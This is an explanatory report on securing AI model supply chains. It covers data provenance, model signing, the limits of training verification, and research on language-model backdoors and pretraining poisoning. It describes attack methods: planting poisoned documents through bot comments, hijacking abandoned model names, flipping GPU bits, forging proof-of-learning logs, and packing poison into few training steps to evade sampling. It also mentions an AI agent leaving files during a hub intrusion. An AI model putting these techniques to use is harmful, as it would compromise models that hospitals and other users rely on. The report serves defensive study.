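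Hashing a picture at collection also doesn't record what happened to it earlier. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has a standard for recording that history. In the example in C2PA's *Content Credentials*, a camera creates a manifest, a signed record attached to the picture, when someone takes a photograph. Editing programs can record later changes, so a resized picture could keep a valid history even though its plain hash would no longer match, as long as every program along the way supports the standard. The latest edition cited here is version 2.3, dated 5 January 2026 (C2PA, *Content Credentials*, 2026).

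Anyone who checks a manifest relies on the identity of its signer. C2PA (2025) describes one list of approved certificate authorities for signers and another for time-stamping services. Time stamps help show that a signature was made while the signer's certificate was still valid. The same credentials can mark a model's outputs. For training data, they show where a picture came from but, according to the NSA guidance, not whether its content is true.

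### What TAIBOM adds

A software bill of materials is a list of a program's components. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to AI systems. Each training dataset gets a signed record with its hash, source address, access time and licence, and several such records form a pack. The record of a trained system refers to the pack, the training code and the resulting weights, and the record of the deployed system refers to those weights. If a dataset later turns out to be bad, a hospital using these records could trace every model trained on it. The records can still be false if the people who sign them are dishonest.

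Safronov and colleagues evaluated TAIBOM's design by comparing its features with those of model cards (short descriptions that developers publish with their models) and of SPDX and CycloneDX, two existing formats for bills of materials. The comparison covers four tasks: declaring training data, detecting poisoned data, detecting tampering with a system, and tracing known software flaws. They did not test TAIBOM on a poisoned dataset or measure its speed or error rate.

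TAIBOM's poisoning detection is a hash comparison. It finds a dataset that somebody changed after signing but not one that was already bad when it was signed, and the paper states that "trusted" in its sense does not mean secure. TAIBOM's advantage over the older formats is also smaller than the paper's summary table implies, because the text acknowledges that CycloneDX supports hash checks. TAIBOM's main addition is the chain of references from data to deployed model.

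For petabyte-scale datasets, Safronov and colleagues suggest signing the hashes of only a sample of the data. This could miss small attacks. If the sample is a random 0.1% of documents, an attacker who alters 250 documents has about a 78% chance of altering none of the sampled ones. An attacker who knows which documents are in the sample can avoid them.

### Poison that arrives before the first hash

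An attacker may not need to alter any data after it is collected. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, also covers pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text. The team trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, each made up of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

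With 250 poisoned documents in their training data, models of every size tested learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, while 100 documents were not enough. This happened even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

If those 250 documents are on the web when the crawler arrives, the developer will hash them with everything else, sign the dataset and enter it in a log. Every later check will pass, because the documents have not changed since they were hashed.

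The result also casts doubt on the advice in the NSA guidance, published five months earlier, to add clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples. In the study's fine-tuning experiments, even a hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference.

However, producing gibberish is fairly harmless, and the team did not test whether such a backdoor would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. They also did not test how an attacker would get the documents past a developer's filters. Two studies from 2026 examine these questions.

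*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) simulates an attacker who uses bots to post comments on ordinary websites. Of the crawled pages sampled, 3.4% had comments. About 72% of the planted comments survived when software extracted the text from the page, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for language and quality. Combined, these rates give an attempt on a random page about a 0.13% chance of ending up in the training data. To place 250 documents, an attacker would have to try around 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting.

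The estimate is based on one public crawl and one set of filters, and some sites may have defences against bots that the simulation did not include. It still weakens the advice to trust claims that appear on many websites, because such a campaign would put the same claim on many sites.

The two studies found different effects after post-training. Graf and colleagues trained models on planted comments that favoured one company over a rival. Ordinary instruction training then removed most of the bias, especially in the larger models. At 1.3 billion parameters, the shift towards the favoured company fell from 19 percentage points to less than 3.

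In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned pretraining data to plant a harmful behaviour that appeared only after a trigger. The behaviour survived post-training on clean data and was stronger in larger models, across sizes from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Tests of the models' abilities on clean inputs did not reveal it. The main experiments poisoned 0.1% of the training text, which is far more than 250 documents, although some effect remained at much lower rates.

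One possible explanation is that instruction training changes how a model answers ordinary questions, including questions about companies, but seldom contains the trigger, so it doesn't correct the hidden behaviour. The comparison can't confirm this, because the teams also used different kinds of poison and different post-training. The hidden behaviour is the more worrying case for the hospital, whose own tests would be unlikely to contain the trigger.

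### Tracing, removing and retraining

Supporters of provenance records can reply that the records become useful once somebody discovers the poison. The developer can then look up where the poisoned documents came from and which models were trained on them, remove those documents and retrain. *From Model to Trust* (Maruseac, 2025) describes a project with this goal, which would list the hashes of models, datasets and related files in a single manifest. People could then look up which models had been trained on a poisoned dataset, ideally before anyone deployed them.

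Somebody has to notice the problem first, and the records do not help them notice it. The NSA guidance treats abrupt changes in a model's performance as a sign of an attack, but a backdoor may cause no visible change until someone uses the trigger.

After that, the developer has to trace a bad output to the documents that caused it. This can work well on a small scale. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tests a method that compares a model's internal representations to find the training examples behind a given output. On a fine-tuning set of 5,000 examples, 5% of them poisoned, nearly everything the method flagged was poisoned, though it started from a prompt that had already triggered the backdoor. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) covers tracing malicious code suggestions, reported by users, to the training files that led to them. One of the methods it describes gives a language model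 the report and one candidate file at a time, which would be impractical for billions of documents unless another method first narrowed the search.

Provenance can do some of that narrowing. If one poisoned image came from an expired domain, the developer can remove everything from that domain and use hashes to find exact copies elsewhere. Hashes will not find a paraphrase, though, and comments on thousands of unrelated websites have no domain in common. Graf and colleagues propose more detailed records for this case. If the developer records which text came from open comment sections, she can filter it separately or drop it. She can also compare two crawls of the same page to see which comments are new. She can do this before training, without waiting for someone to discover an attack.

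A developer may not have to remove every poisoned document. Since 100 documents failed to plant the gibberish backdoor and 250 succeeded, removing 150 of the 250 would probably have prevented it. Other behaviours may need fewer documents, so a developer could not assume that leaving 100 in the data is safe.

Retraining is the most expensive step. Continued training on clean data is cheaper, and in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* it slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language, at a speed that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. But the behaviour that Hu and colleagues planted survived clean post-training. To be confident that the poison is gone, a developer may have to retrain from scratch on the cleaned data.

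The hospital can do that for its own fine-tuning. It has perhaps tens of thousands of scans, knows where each came from, and can repeat the training at modest cost. It cannot retrain the base model, and may not learn that there is a reason to. Safronov and colleagues leave the recall of compromised components to future work. In its guidance, the NSA asks developers of base models to certify that their training data contained no *known* compromised data, but that certificate will not cover poison discovered a year later. The hospital's records would show which version of the base model it used. Beyond that, it depends on the publisher having kept equally good records and being willing to pay to retrain the model.

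## Signing model weights

If the publisher of the hospital's base model signed its files, the hospital can check that it received the files the publisher released, though not how the publisher collected the training data. Software companies have signed programs for decades, but models are harder to sign because they consist of many files, some of them tens of gigabytes. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains why the two usual methods work badly. If the publisher signs the whole model as one package, it has to sign and distribute everything again after even a small change to a settings file. If it signs each file separately, somebody can combine files from different releases, and every signature will still be valid.

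The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models on 4 April 2025. The tool can sign models of any format and size, according to *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025). In June the same group, from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, published the signature format as a standard called OMS in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025).

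### From files to a signature

Suppose the publisher's model consists of four files. The tool hashes each one and lists the results in a manifest, which might look like this (with invented, shortened hashes):

```
chat_template.jinja    41c7...
config.json            9be0...
model.safetensors      d25a...
tokenizer.json         07f3...
```

The publisher then signs the manifest, so one signature covers all four files and the fact that they belong together. The tool puts the manifest and signature in an envelope and adds what a verifier needs to check them, such as a certificate. The result, called a bundle, is a small separate file, and the model's own files don't change.

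To verify the model, the hospital checks the signature on the manifest, hashes its own copies of the files and compares the hashes with those in the manifest. In Red Hat's demonstration, someone signs a small IBM model, deletes `config.json` and verifies the model again. The check fails, although the weights are intact.

The publisher can sign with a private key alone, or with a key and a certificate that ties the key to a name. It can also use Sigstore's "keyless" method, which uses a key that nobody has to keep. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how a developer or a training program logs in with an existing account and gets a certificate from Sigstore that links the account to a new key. The certificate is valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into Sigstore's public log, and the publisher distributes proof of their inclusion in the log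 with the model. People can still verify the signature after the certificate expires.

The checking software has had a serious bug. According to Sigstore's release notes, when verification failed in version 1.0, the command-line tool could also print that it had passed and report success to the program that called it. An automated pipeline could therefore have accepted an altered model. Version 1.0.1 fixed this. Versions 1.1.0 and 1.1.1 added support for keys stored in dedicated hardware and for private Sigstore servers.

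### Whose signature to expect

Anyone can sign a model, so a valid signature alone doesn't show that the model came from the expected publisher. To check a Sigstore signature, the verifier has to tell the tool which identity she expects and which login service should have confirmed it. The hospital must therefore find out in advance which account its publisher uses, from a source that an attacker is unlikely to control.

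NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download NVIDIA's certificate from the same server that hosts the model catalogue. If an intruder took over that server, a user who downloaded a new certificate with every model could receive the intruder's certificate and model. The hospital would do better to download the certificate once, compare it with a copy from another source and keep it.

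The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, bases its recommendations in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) on the signer's identity. In its scheme, every signed statement has the form "identity A claims this about model X". The claim may be that the model has a certain hash, that A made it by a certain process from certain inputs, or that the model has some other property, such as a benchmark score. The hospital first decides whether it trusts A and only then checks the signature.

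CoSAI sorts signing practices into three levels of maturity. At the first, a signature ties the model's files to their creator. At the second, signatures also link the model to the models and other components it came from. The third adds structured information about how developers made and tested the model, which lets an organisation's software enforce rules, such as rejecting any model trained on data the organisation doesn't trust. The levels measure how much people have recorded about a model, so a model at level three could still be more dangerous than one at level one.

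CoSAI also recommends signing at the end of training and again at publication, because an insider could alter the model in between. Users should verify the model after downloading it and, ideally, again just before loading it. The second check would detect whether someone had replaced the approved file on the hospital's server.

### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA reports that it has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and calls itself the first major model hub to offer signatures. Its NVIDIA AI Enterprise documentation says only that the company has started signing models in the catalogue and that complete coverage is an "eventual goal". The two accounts may differ because the catalogue also contains other companies' models.

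In a prototype described in OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), Kaggle, Google's hub for models and datasets, signs each model automatically during upload, under the uploader's account. Authors don't have to learn anything new, which probably matters more for adoption than any detail of the format. But a signature made at upload cannot reveal a change made between training and upload. The hub also obtains the certificate on the author's behalf, so a dishonest or compromised hub could sign in her name, and she would find out only if she monitored the log.

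Hugging Face, the largest source of open models, takes another approach to security. It scans uploads for malware and leaked passwords or keys, and also uses scanners from two outside companies, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025). PyTorch Hub does no automatic scanning or integrity checking. Malware scanners look for harmful code, so they would probably miss a change like the one Han and colleagues made, where the model's only flaw was false information about insulin.

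Neither NVIDIA's announcement nor OpenSSF's case study reports how many users verify what they download. The number may be small, since verification usually takes extra work. NVIDIA's NIM software, which runs its models, automatically compares downloaded files with stored checksums, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes checking the signature as a separate step that requires installing another tool. Checksums catch damaged downloads, but an attacker who replaces the files may be able to replace the checksums too. Sigstore has introduced a program that validates models on servers managed with Kubernetes, a common system for running software on many machines. Automatic checks like this seem more likely to become routine than manual ones.

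### Swapped files and borrowed names

If an attacker swaps the weights on a hub, the new file's hash does not match the manifest and verification fails. But a malicious or compromised hub could remove the signature along with the original weights, and a hospital that accepts unsigned models would see nothing unusual. CoSAI therefore overstates the protection when it concludes that signing "completely" eliminates the risk from such a hub. Hubs do get broken into. HiddenLayer has analysed files that an AI agent left in public repositories during an intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026.

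An attacker who can obtain a publisher's name may not need to break into anything. Hugging Face identifies a model by its author and title, and when an author deletes their account, anyone can register the name again. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, show that the new owner can then upload a malicious model under the old title, and that every program that fetches the model by name will receive it.

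Users are even less likely to notice if one company takes over another's models. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so everything keeps working when the old account disappears. Once an attacker registers the old name, the redirect stops and requests to the old address return her model instead.

Saraf and Balassiano found abandoned names among the models offered on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. On each service they took over one name, uploaded a model with hidden code that connected back to their own computer, and gained access to the environment running it. They told Google in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose author accounts no longer exist and blocks their deployment on Vertex AI.

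A signature would have revealed the takeover only if the verifier required the original publisher's identity. The attacker can validly sign her model under her own identity, so a program that accepts any valid signature will load it. The same applies to look-alike names that differ from the real one by a letter. Hubs that sign under their users' accounts, as in the Kaggle experiment, should not use the account name alone as the identity in the certificate, because whoever re-registered the name could then sign as the previous owner.

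### Stolen keys and old versions

An attacker who steals a signing key can make signatures that pass every check. Signing also cannot reveal changes made before a file is signed, because the publisher's own process signs the altered file. This happened in the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, when intruders inserted their code before the company signed its software. CoSAI gives the attack as an example of a leaked key, but the intruders did not need to steal one.

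Keyless signing reduces the risk of theft because there is no long-lived key to steal. An attacker has to take over the publisher's account or training system instead, and any signature she makes is recorded in the public log. *model-signing 1.1.1*, the documentation for the OpenSSF tool, tells signers to watch the log for unexpected uses of their identity. A publisher that spots one can warn people, though anyone who downloaded the model in the meantime may already have run it. A publisher that signs with an ordinary key and no log might never learn that its key had been stolen.

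A valid signature does not show that a model is the latest version. Suppose the publisher discovers poisoned data in version 1 of its model and releases version 2. An attacker who controls a download site can keep serving version 1, and its signature will still be valid because the publisher did sign those files. Sigstore's signatures are meant to remain valid after the signing certificate expires, so its expiry will not stop the attacker either. To detect a rollback, the hospital needs to know which version is current. The publisher could, for example, sign a short statement naming the current version every week, and the hospital's software could reject any statement more than a week old.

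### Files the signature does not cover

People who think of a model as only its weights may leave its other files unsigned, but altering some of these can change the model's behaviour just as much. One is the tokenizer, which maps each word or piece of a word to a number. Suppose someone swaps the numbers for "left" and "right" in the hospital's copy. When the model correctly finds a mass in the left lung on an X-ray, it produces the number for "left", which the altered tokenizer turns into "right". The report then names the wrong lung, even though the weights are unchanged.

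Attackers can also target the chat template, as *Conjunctive Poisoning* showed. Another target is an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour when loaded on top of it. Adapters often come from someone other than the model's publisher, so the publisher's signature cannot cover them and the hospital needs a separate one.

If the manifest lists the tokenizer and template, any change to them makes verification fail. An added file may not, because version 1.1.0 of the tool has an option to ignore files that are in the model's folder but not in the manifest. This is convenient when a user keeps notes there, but dangerous if her software also loads the ignored files. According to Sigstore's release notes, the signature can also list the files the publisher left out, and the verifier's tool can skip those automatically. The hospital should check that list before relying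 on a successful result.

### Bits that change in memory

Verification checks the files on disk, but an attacker may be able to change the weights after the computer copies them into the memory of a graphics processor. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) did this in *GPUHammer* with Rowhammer, a technique in which a program reads certain rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip.

One flipped bit can be enough because of how computers store numbers. In the 16-bit format used in the experiment, five bits form the exponent, which sets the size of the number. Flipping the highest of these from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical weight by 65,536, so a weight of 0.05 becomes about 3,277.

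*GPUHammer* reports the effect on five image-recognition models. The attackers made up to 50 attempts per model, each aimed at a different weight, and recorded the worst result. The accuracy of one model, ResNet50, was 80.26% before the attack:

| Flipped bit | Position in the number | ResNet50's accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| D₁ | highest bit of the exponent | 0.08% |
| D₃ | highest bit of the exponent | 0.02% |
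| B₁ | fractional part | 80.24% |
| B₂ | fractional part | 80.24% |

For the attack to work, the attacker had to run programs on the GPU the victim was using, an Nvidia A6000 with error-correcting memory switched off. Across four banks of its memory, the experiments flipped only eight bits. They flipped none on an A100 or an RTX 3080, although other chips of the same types might behave differently. Turning on error correction stops this attack by repairing single flipped bits, but it reduces available memory by 6.5% and slows machine-learning programs by 3–10%.

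A hospital with its own GPU and no outside users therefore faces little risk from this attack. It would also notice if a model were suddenly wrong almost every time. Subtler changes are more worrying, and *GPUHammer* cites earlier work on other hardware that planted backdoors by flipping several bits. A signature on the files doesn't reveal any of these changes, so the hospital would have to hash the weights again in memory while the model is running to find them.

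### When someone converts the model

Many people run a quantised version of a model rather than the files the publisher signed. Quantising stores each weight in perhaps 4 bits instead of 16, so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. Quantising, fine-tuning and merging (combining the weights of several models) all change almost every byte, so the publisher's signature remains valid for the original files but not for the new ones. A third party usually makes the quantised version and could add a backdoor while doing so.

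That third party could sign the new file. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that the signature would show who made the file but not that it came faithfully from the original, because a dishonest person can sign a backdoored file too. To check that it did, someone has to quantise the original again and compare the two files.

She can do this only if she knows exactly how the first person did it. In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded Hugging Face repositories of models in GGUF, a popular format for quantised models. For 148 of them, the original weights and any calibration data were available. But none recorded the compiler, processor type and settings used to build the quantising program, and only 19 listed the program's release. On the strictest reading, nobody could verify any of the 198 from the recorded information.

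The zero overstates the problem, because GGUF has no field for the build environment, so no publisher could have passed that part of the test by filling in the file properly. A verifier can also guess missing details. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight quantised files from four repositories, all by the same publisher. Using only the information on each model's page, they succeeded with one. When they added two missing details, they recreated seven of the eight exactly on an x86 processor and five on an Arm processor.

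The first detail was the number format used for each part of the model. The publisher had stored some parts more precisely than the 4-bit weights suggested by the label "Q4_K_M". The second was a compiler setting that determines whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Forcing it to round twice made both types of processor produce identical 4-bit files. In a separate test, rounding twice raised the model's perplexity by 0.06%, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

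A quantising program often uses a file of calibration statistics showing which weights matter most. When Liu and Tsai recalculated one of these files from the same text, none of its 186 entries exactly matched the published version, and using it changed 141 of the 335 blocks of weights in the quantised model. Whoever converts the model therefore has to supply the original statistics.

The proposed remedy is a signed record of the conversion. It contains the hash of the source weights, the number formats, the hash of the calibration file, the build environment, and the tokenizer and template. A hospital can check the publisher's signature on the original weights, confirm that the record names those weights, repeat the conversion, and compare the result with the file it downloaded. If the source is also a converted copy, as it usually is for GGUF, the hospital has to check that earlier conversion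 too. Since anyone can repeat the work, one independent checker could do it for many hospitals.

Accepting a near match instead could let some tampering through. Liu and Tsai tested whether statistics could separate harmless rounding differences from tampering. The test could miss random changes to as many as 0.2% of the weights, and it did not detect a targeted change at all. Even requiring an exact match doesn't stop an attacker from designing the original weights to misbehave only after quantising. An honest conversion will then reproduce the bad behaviour exactly.

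A merge that only averages weights should be easier to repeat, provided the record names the parent models and their proportions. Fine-tuning is harder to repeat because tiny rounding differences accumulate over thousands of training steps. The hospital can still sign a record that names the base model, its own scans and the resulting weights. In CoSAI's scheme this adds one link to the chain of signatures, but an outsider has to trust the hospital's account of the training.

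An AI bill of materials, such as TAIBOM's, can hold all these statements in one place. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif objects that the older formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, describe a model's ancestry without cryptographically verifying it. A bill of materials can include hashes, but somebody still has to sign it and somebody else has to check the files against it. OpenSSF plans software that would generate such lists for models on hubs.

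### When the publisher is the attacker

None of this helps if the publisher is malicious. It can train a backdoor into a model, sign the files, enter the signature in a public log and supply a complete bill of materials. The hospital's checks will all pass, because the files are exactly the ones the publisher signed.

Supporters of signing reply that a signature makes the publisher accountable. If a signed model turns out to contain a backdoor, the company can't blame somebody else for altering the file after release without admitting that it lost control of its key or account. CoSAI expects users to withdraw their trust from anyone caught making false claims. The hospital could then remove the publisher from its list of accepted signers, which would block all of the publisher's models at once, including copies on other hubs.

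CoSAI goes further and claims that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". This seems doubtful. A signature can clear a company of responsibility for a file that somebody else altered, but it is evidence against the company if the file was faulty when signed.

Accountability deters publishers that have a reputation to lose. It does little against someone who signs with a new email account and can open another tomorrow, so the hospital should accept only identities it has independent reason to trust. Accountability also depends on someone discovering the backdoor, and attackers can build backdoors that no practical test will find. Even after a discovery, revocation protects only users who check again. If the hospital verified its model in March and the publisher withdrew it in June, the hospital would keep using it until its software next checked the list.

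## Linking a trained model to the data and steps that produced it

The hospital can check who published its base model, and the publisher may be able to show a signed dataset. Neither is evidence that the publisher trained the model on that dataset and nothing else. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) also points out that open models often go through many stages of modification and redistribution. Any contributor can add a backdoor, and having many contributors makes it harder to work out who was responsible.

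This matters more because the hospital can't reliably test the finished model for backdoors. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that for some backdoors no practical test exists.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In one example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or refuse loans. The bank tests the model on applications it kept back and finds it accurate. But the company has built in a way to flip any decision, and it sells applicants advice on which digits of the requested amount to change.

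The company's training procedure produces a classifier h̃ and a secret key. With the key, the company can turn any input x into a nearby input x′ on which h̃ gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can distinguish h̃ from an honestly trained classifier.

One construction uses digital signatures and works on any classifier. The company adds a small circuit that reads part of each input as a message and another part as a signature on it. If the signature is valid, the circuit determines the output. Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature, so a tester without the key cannot feasibly find even one input on which the original and altered classifiers differ. The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse (one-way functions), which most of cryptography also assumes. However, somebody who examined the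 weights might recognise the circuit.

Another construction withstands a full examination of the weights and training data, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for much simpler models. In one of these, the network multiplies the input by random numbers, takes the cosines of the results, and learns only how much weight to give each cosine. The company draws the random numbers from a distribution that contains a secret direction. Adding the key to an input shifts every angle by about half a turn, which reverses the sign of every cosine and therefore the answer. A tester would have to solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible to tell these numbers from ordinary random ones.

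The hospital's model is far more complicated than this. Developers normally adjust all of a network's weights over many steps, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor in the starting values would survive this training. They also think backdoors made by poisoning data would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because statistical methods can pick up traces of the poison. Their claim that detecting backdoors in classifiers "is impossible" therefore means that no test can rule out every backdoor, though tests can still find some.

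A backdoor built with the signature construction can survive further training. The hospital could instead run the model on several slightly noisy copies of each input and average the answers, which cancels the effect of small changes to the input even if no one has found the backdoor. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that uses larger changes.

Alternatively, the hospital could ask the company to prove that it trained the model honestly. In the cosine construction, though, the company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so the proof has to cover those too. The hospital could supply the random numbers, or the company could prove that it drew them correctly. Several servers could also generate them jointly, which works as long as at least one is honest.

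### A chain of weight hashes

Training proceeds in steps. At each one, the training program runs the model on a batch of examples, works out how each weight contributed to the errors, and adjusts the weights slightly. Nagaraj (2026), in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, proposes a hash chain to record these steps in models that keep learning after deployment. If W_t is the weights and B_t the data batch at step t, the chain is:

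```
h_0 = Hash(W_0)
h_t = Hash(W_t ‖ h_{t−1} ‖ Hash(B_t))
```

This works like Haber and Stornetta's chain. If the trainer later replaces W₂ or swaps two batches in the record, anyone who kept the final hash can detect the change.

The chain does not prove that W_t came from training on B_t, because a hash function accepts any input. A trainer could add poisoned documents to a batch and enter the hash of the clean version. It could also skip the recorded training, fill the record with invented weights, and put a finished model at the end. If it has to publish each hash as training proceeds, it cannot make up the whole chain afterwards, but it can still enter hashes of the wrong batch or weights at every step.

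Nagaraj also considers an owner who hides updates. An auditor can run the live model on a fixed set of inputs and compare its outputs with those recorded at approval. But some changes to the weights will affect the outputs too little to cross any threshold the auditor sets. Nagaraj concludes that such monitoring can reduce the need for periodic inspections with full access but cannot replace them.

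### The cost of keeping the weights

To check a step, a verifier needs the weights themselves. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB at 2 bytes per parameter, so 10,000 snapshots take up 1.4 petabytes (PB). Repeating a step exactly also requires the state of the optimiser, the part of the training program that calculates how far to move each weight. Common optimisers store two extra numbers per weight, which adds 560 GB per snapshot at 4 bytes each.

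| What the trainer keeps from 10,000 steps | Space | What a verifier can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and optimiser state | 7 PB | Repeat any step, given the data and settings |
| Weights only | 1.4 PB | Examine the model as it was at any step |
| Every 100th set of weights | 14 TB | Examine the model at 100 points |
| 32-byte hashes only | 320 kB | Recognise an exact copy of the weights |

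The hashes take up less space than a photograph, but nobody can turn them back into weights. If the trainer keeps only the hashes, a verifier who wants to check step 5,000 has no weights to start from. The trainer could repeat the whole run to recreate the weights, but rounding differences would probably change some of them slightly and produce completely different hashes. The verifier could not tell whether the new weights were nearly right or entirely wrong. If somebody later discovered a backdoor, investigators would have no snapshots to check for when it appeared.

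Banerjee and Aarne suggest storing some or all of the following at every step: the weights before and after, the adjustments, the optimiser state, the random seeds and the data. They acknowledge that this would probably create major storage bottlenecks and call for research into a version that scales.

### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a log that lets someone else repeat parts of the training. The trainer stores snapshots of the weights at intervals, along with a list of the data points used between them, signatures of those data points, and settings such as the model's architecture and optimiser. The verifier loads one snapshot, repeats the next k steps, and accepts the segment if the distance between her result and the trainer's next snapshot is below a threshold δ. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) formally defines a log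 as valid if every recorded update passes this test.

The threshold has to allow for rounding differences. According to *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), the verifier should set it above the error expected from repeating the same steps, but far below the distance between two runs that made different random choices.

The trainer has to store the snapshots, and the verifier has to repeat part of the training. Repeating 5% of the steps takes roughly 5% of the original computing power. If she checks only the largest updates to save effort, a trainer who knows this can compute those honestly and use poisoned data in smaller ones. She can avoid this problem by choosing segments at random after the trainer has committed to the log.

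A forger can also exploit the threshold. Suppose he wants to invent an innocent history for a backdoored model. Its weights lie at a distance of 100 from a random starting point, and the verifier accepts differences of up to 0.1. He makes up 2,000 snapshots along a straight line between the two points, each 0.05 from the last. He declares a learning rate (which sets the size of the adjustments) so low that training would barely move the weights. When the verifier repeats any segment, her result is about 0.05 from his next snapshot, so she accepts it. She could reject absurdly low learning rates, but he could look for settings that just satisfy her rule.

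Even when no one has deliberately forged it, a passing log is weaker evidence than it seems. The distance reduces billions of differences to a single number, so, as *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) notes, several different checkpoints may fall below the threshold. Repeating the steps shows that the trainer's account is plausible, but a small, targeted edit to the weights might still go unnoticed.

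### Checking whether the listed data left a trace

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, look in the model itself for evidence of the data it was trained on. Models temporarily overfit to examples they have just seen, predicting them unusually well. If the trainer's transcript lists a document in a recent batch, the verifier can load the snapshot from that point and check whether the model predicts the document better than she would otherwise expect. She needs the transcript, the data and some snapshots, but for this check she only has to run the model, not train it.

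Their protocol also has the trainer commit to the random seed in advance, so that the trainer cannot change it later to fit a false account. If the verifier also contributed to the seed, the protocol would partly answer the objection from Goldwasser and colleagues about tampered randomness.

Choi and colleagues report that their methods caught a wide variety of attacks, including all those then known against proof-of-learning. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reports later tests in which the overfitting check did not reliably detect extra data. If a trainer uses every document on its list and adds 250 poisoned ones, the listed documents will still leave their usual traces, and the verifier has no reason to test for documents she has never seen.

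### Repeating a sample of steps

A verifier can catch undeclared data by repeating a training step with only the declared batch and checking whether the result matches. But this requires the weights and data, which the trainer may want to keep secret. For treaties between states, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that part of the declared work be repeated in a data centre that every party trusts not to leak, and call this "a tall order".

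The scheme also accounts for how a data centre has used its chips. If the declared work takes up nearly all the available chip-hours, too few are left for a large secret training run. This accounting would not reveal a small amount of poisoned data, because training on 250 extra documents takes very little time.

Liu and Sharma check the training on the trainer's own machines. A program running alongside the training adds an entry to a signed hash chain at every step. Each entry covers the data batch, the optimiser state, and a "sketch" of the weights before and after the step. The program makes the sketch by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed, narrower matrix and hashing the result. It also repeats a random 1% of the steps while the necessary weights are still in memory. This avoids storing petabytes of snapshots, but nobody can later check a step that the program didn't repeat.

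Training a model with 2 billion parameters on two GPUs took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. Liu and Sharma report that the system detected added, removed or substituted data with near certainty whenever the amount was large enough to matter for poisoning.

In those tests the tampering was spread evenly over the run, which makes it easier to catch. If a trainer slips one poisoned document into each of 250 steps, and the program repeats each step with a probability of 1%, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92%. If the trainer packs all 250 documents into ten steps, the chance falls to about 10%. Poisoning so few steps might not plant a lasting backdoor, but a verifier worried about it can use more compute to repeat more steps.

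A trainer could also train the model honestly and then try to alter the finished weights without changing the sketch. Liu and Sharma tried this on a model with 100 million parameters, and the sketch detected every altered version they report.

The system's main weakness is that the checking program runs on a machine the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma therefore obfuscate the program's code and assume that the trainer cannot forge, extract or modify it, but a well-funded company might be able to. The approach seems better suited to Liu and Sharma's goal of making research results comparable than to catching a publisher determined to deceive its users.

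### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the trainer's machine or show anyone the data. The trainer publishes commitments to the dataset and the weights, then proves that running the declared algorithm on that dataset produces those weights. The verifier checks a short proof instead of repeating the training. In ZkAudit, a scheme described in the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), auditors can later ask further questions about the committed data and model, such as whether the dataset contains a document since found to be poisoned.

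Proving a single use of a model already takes a lot of computation, and proving its training takes more, because training repeats a similar computation many times, adjusts the weights each time, and involves random choices. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, an earlier system, needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take about 104 days.

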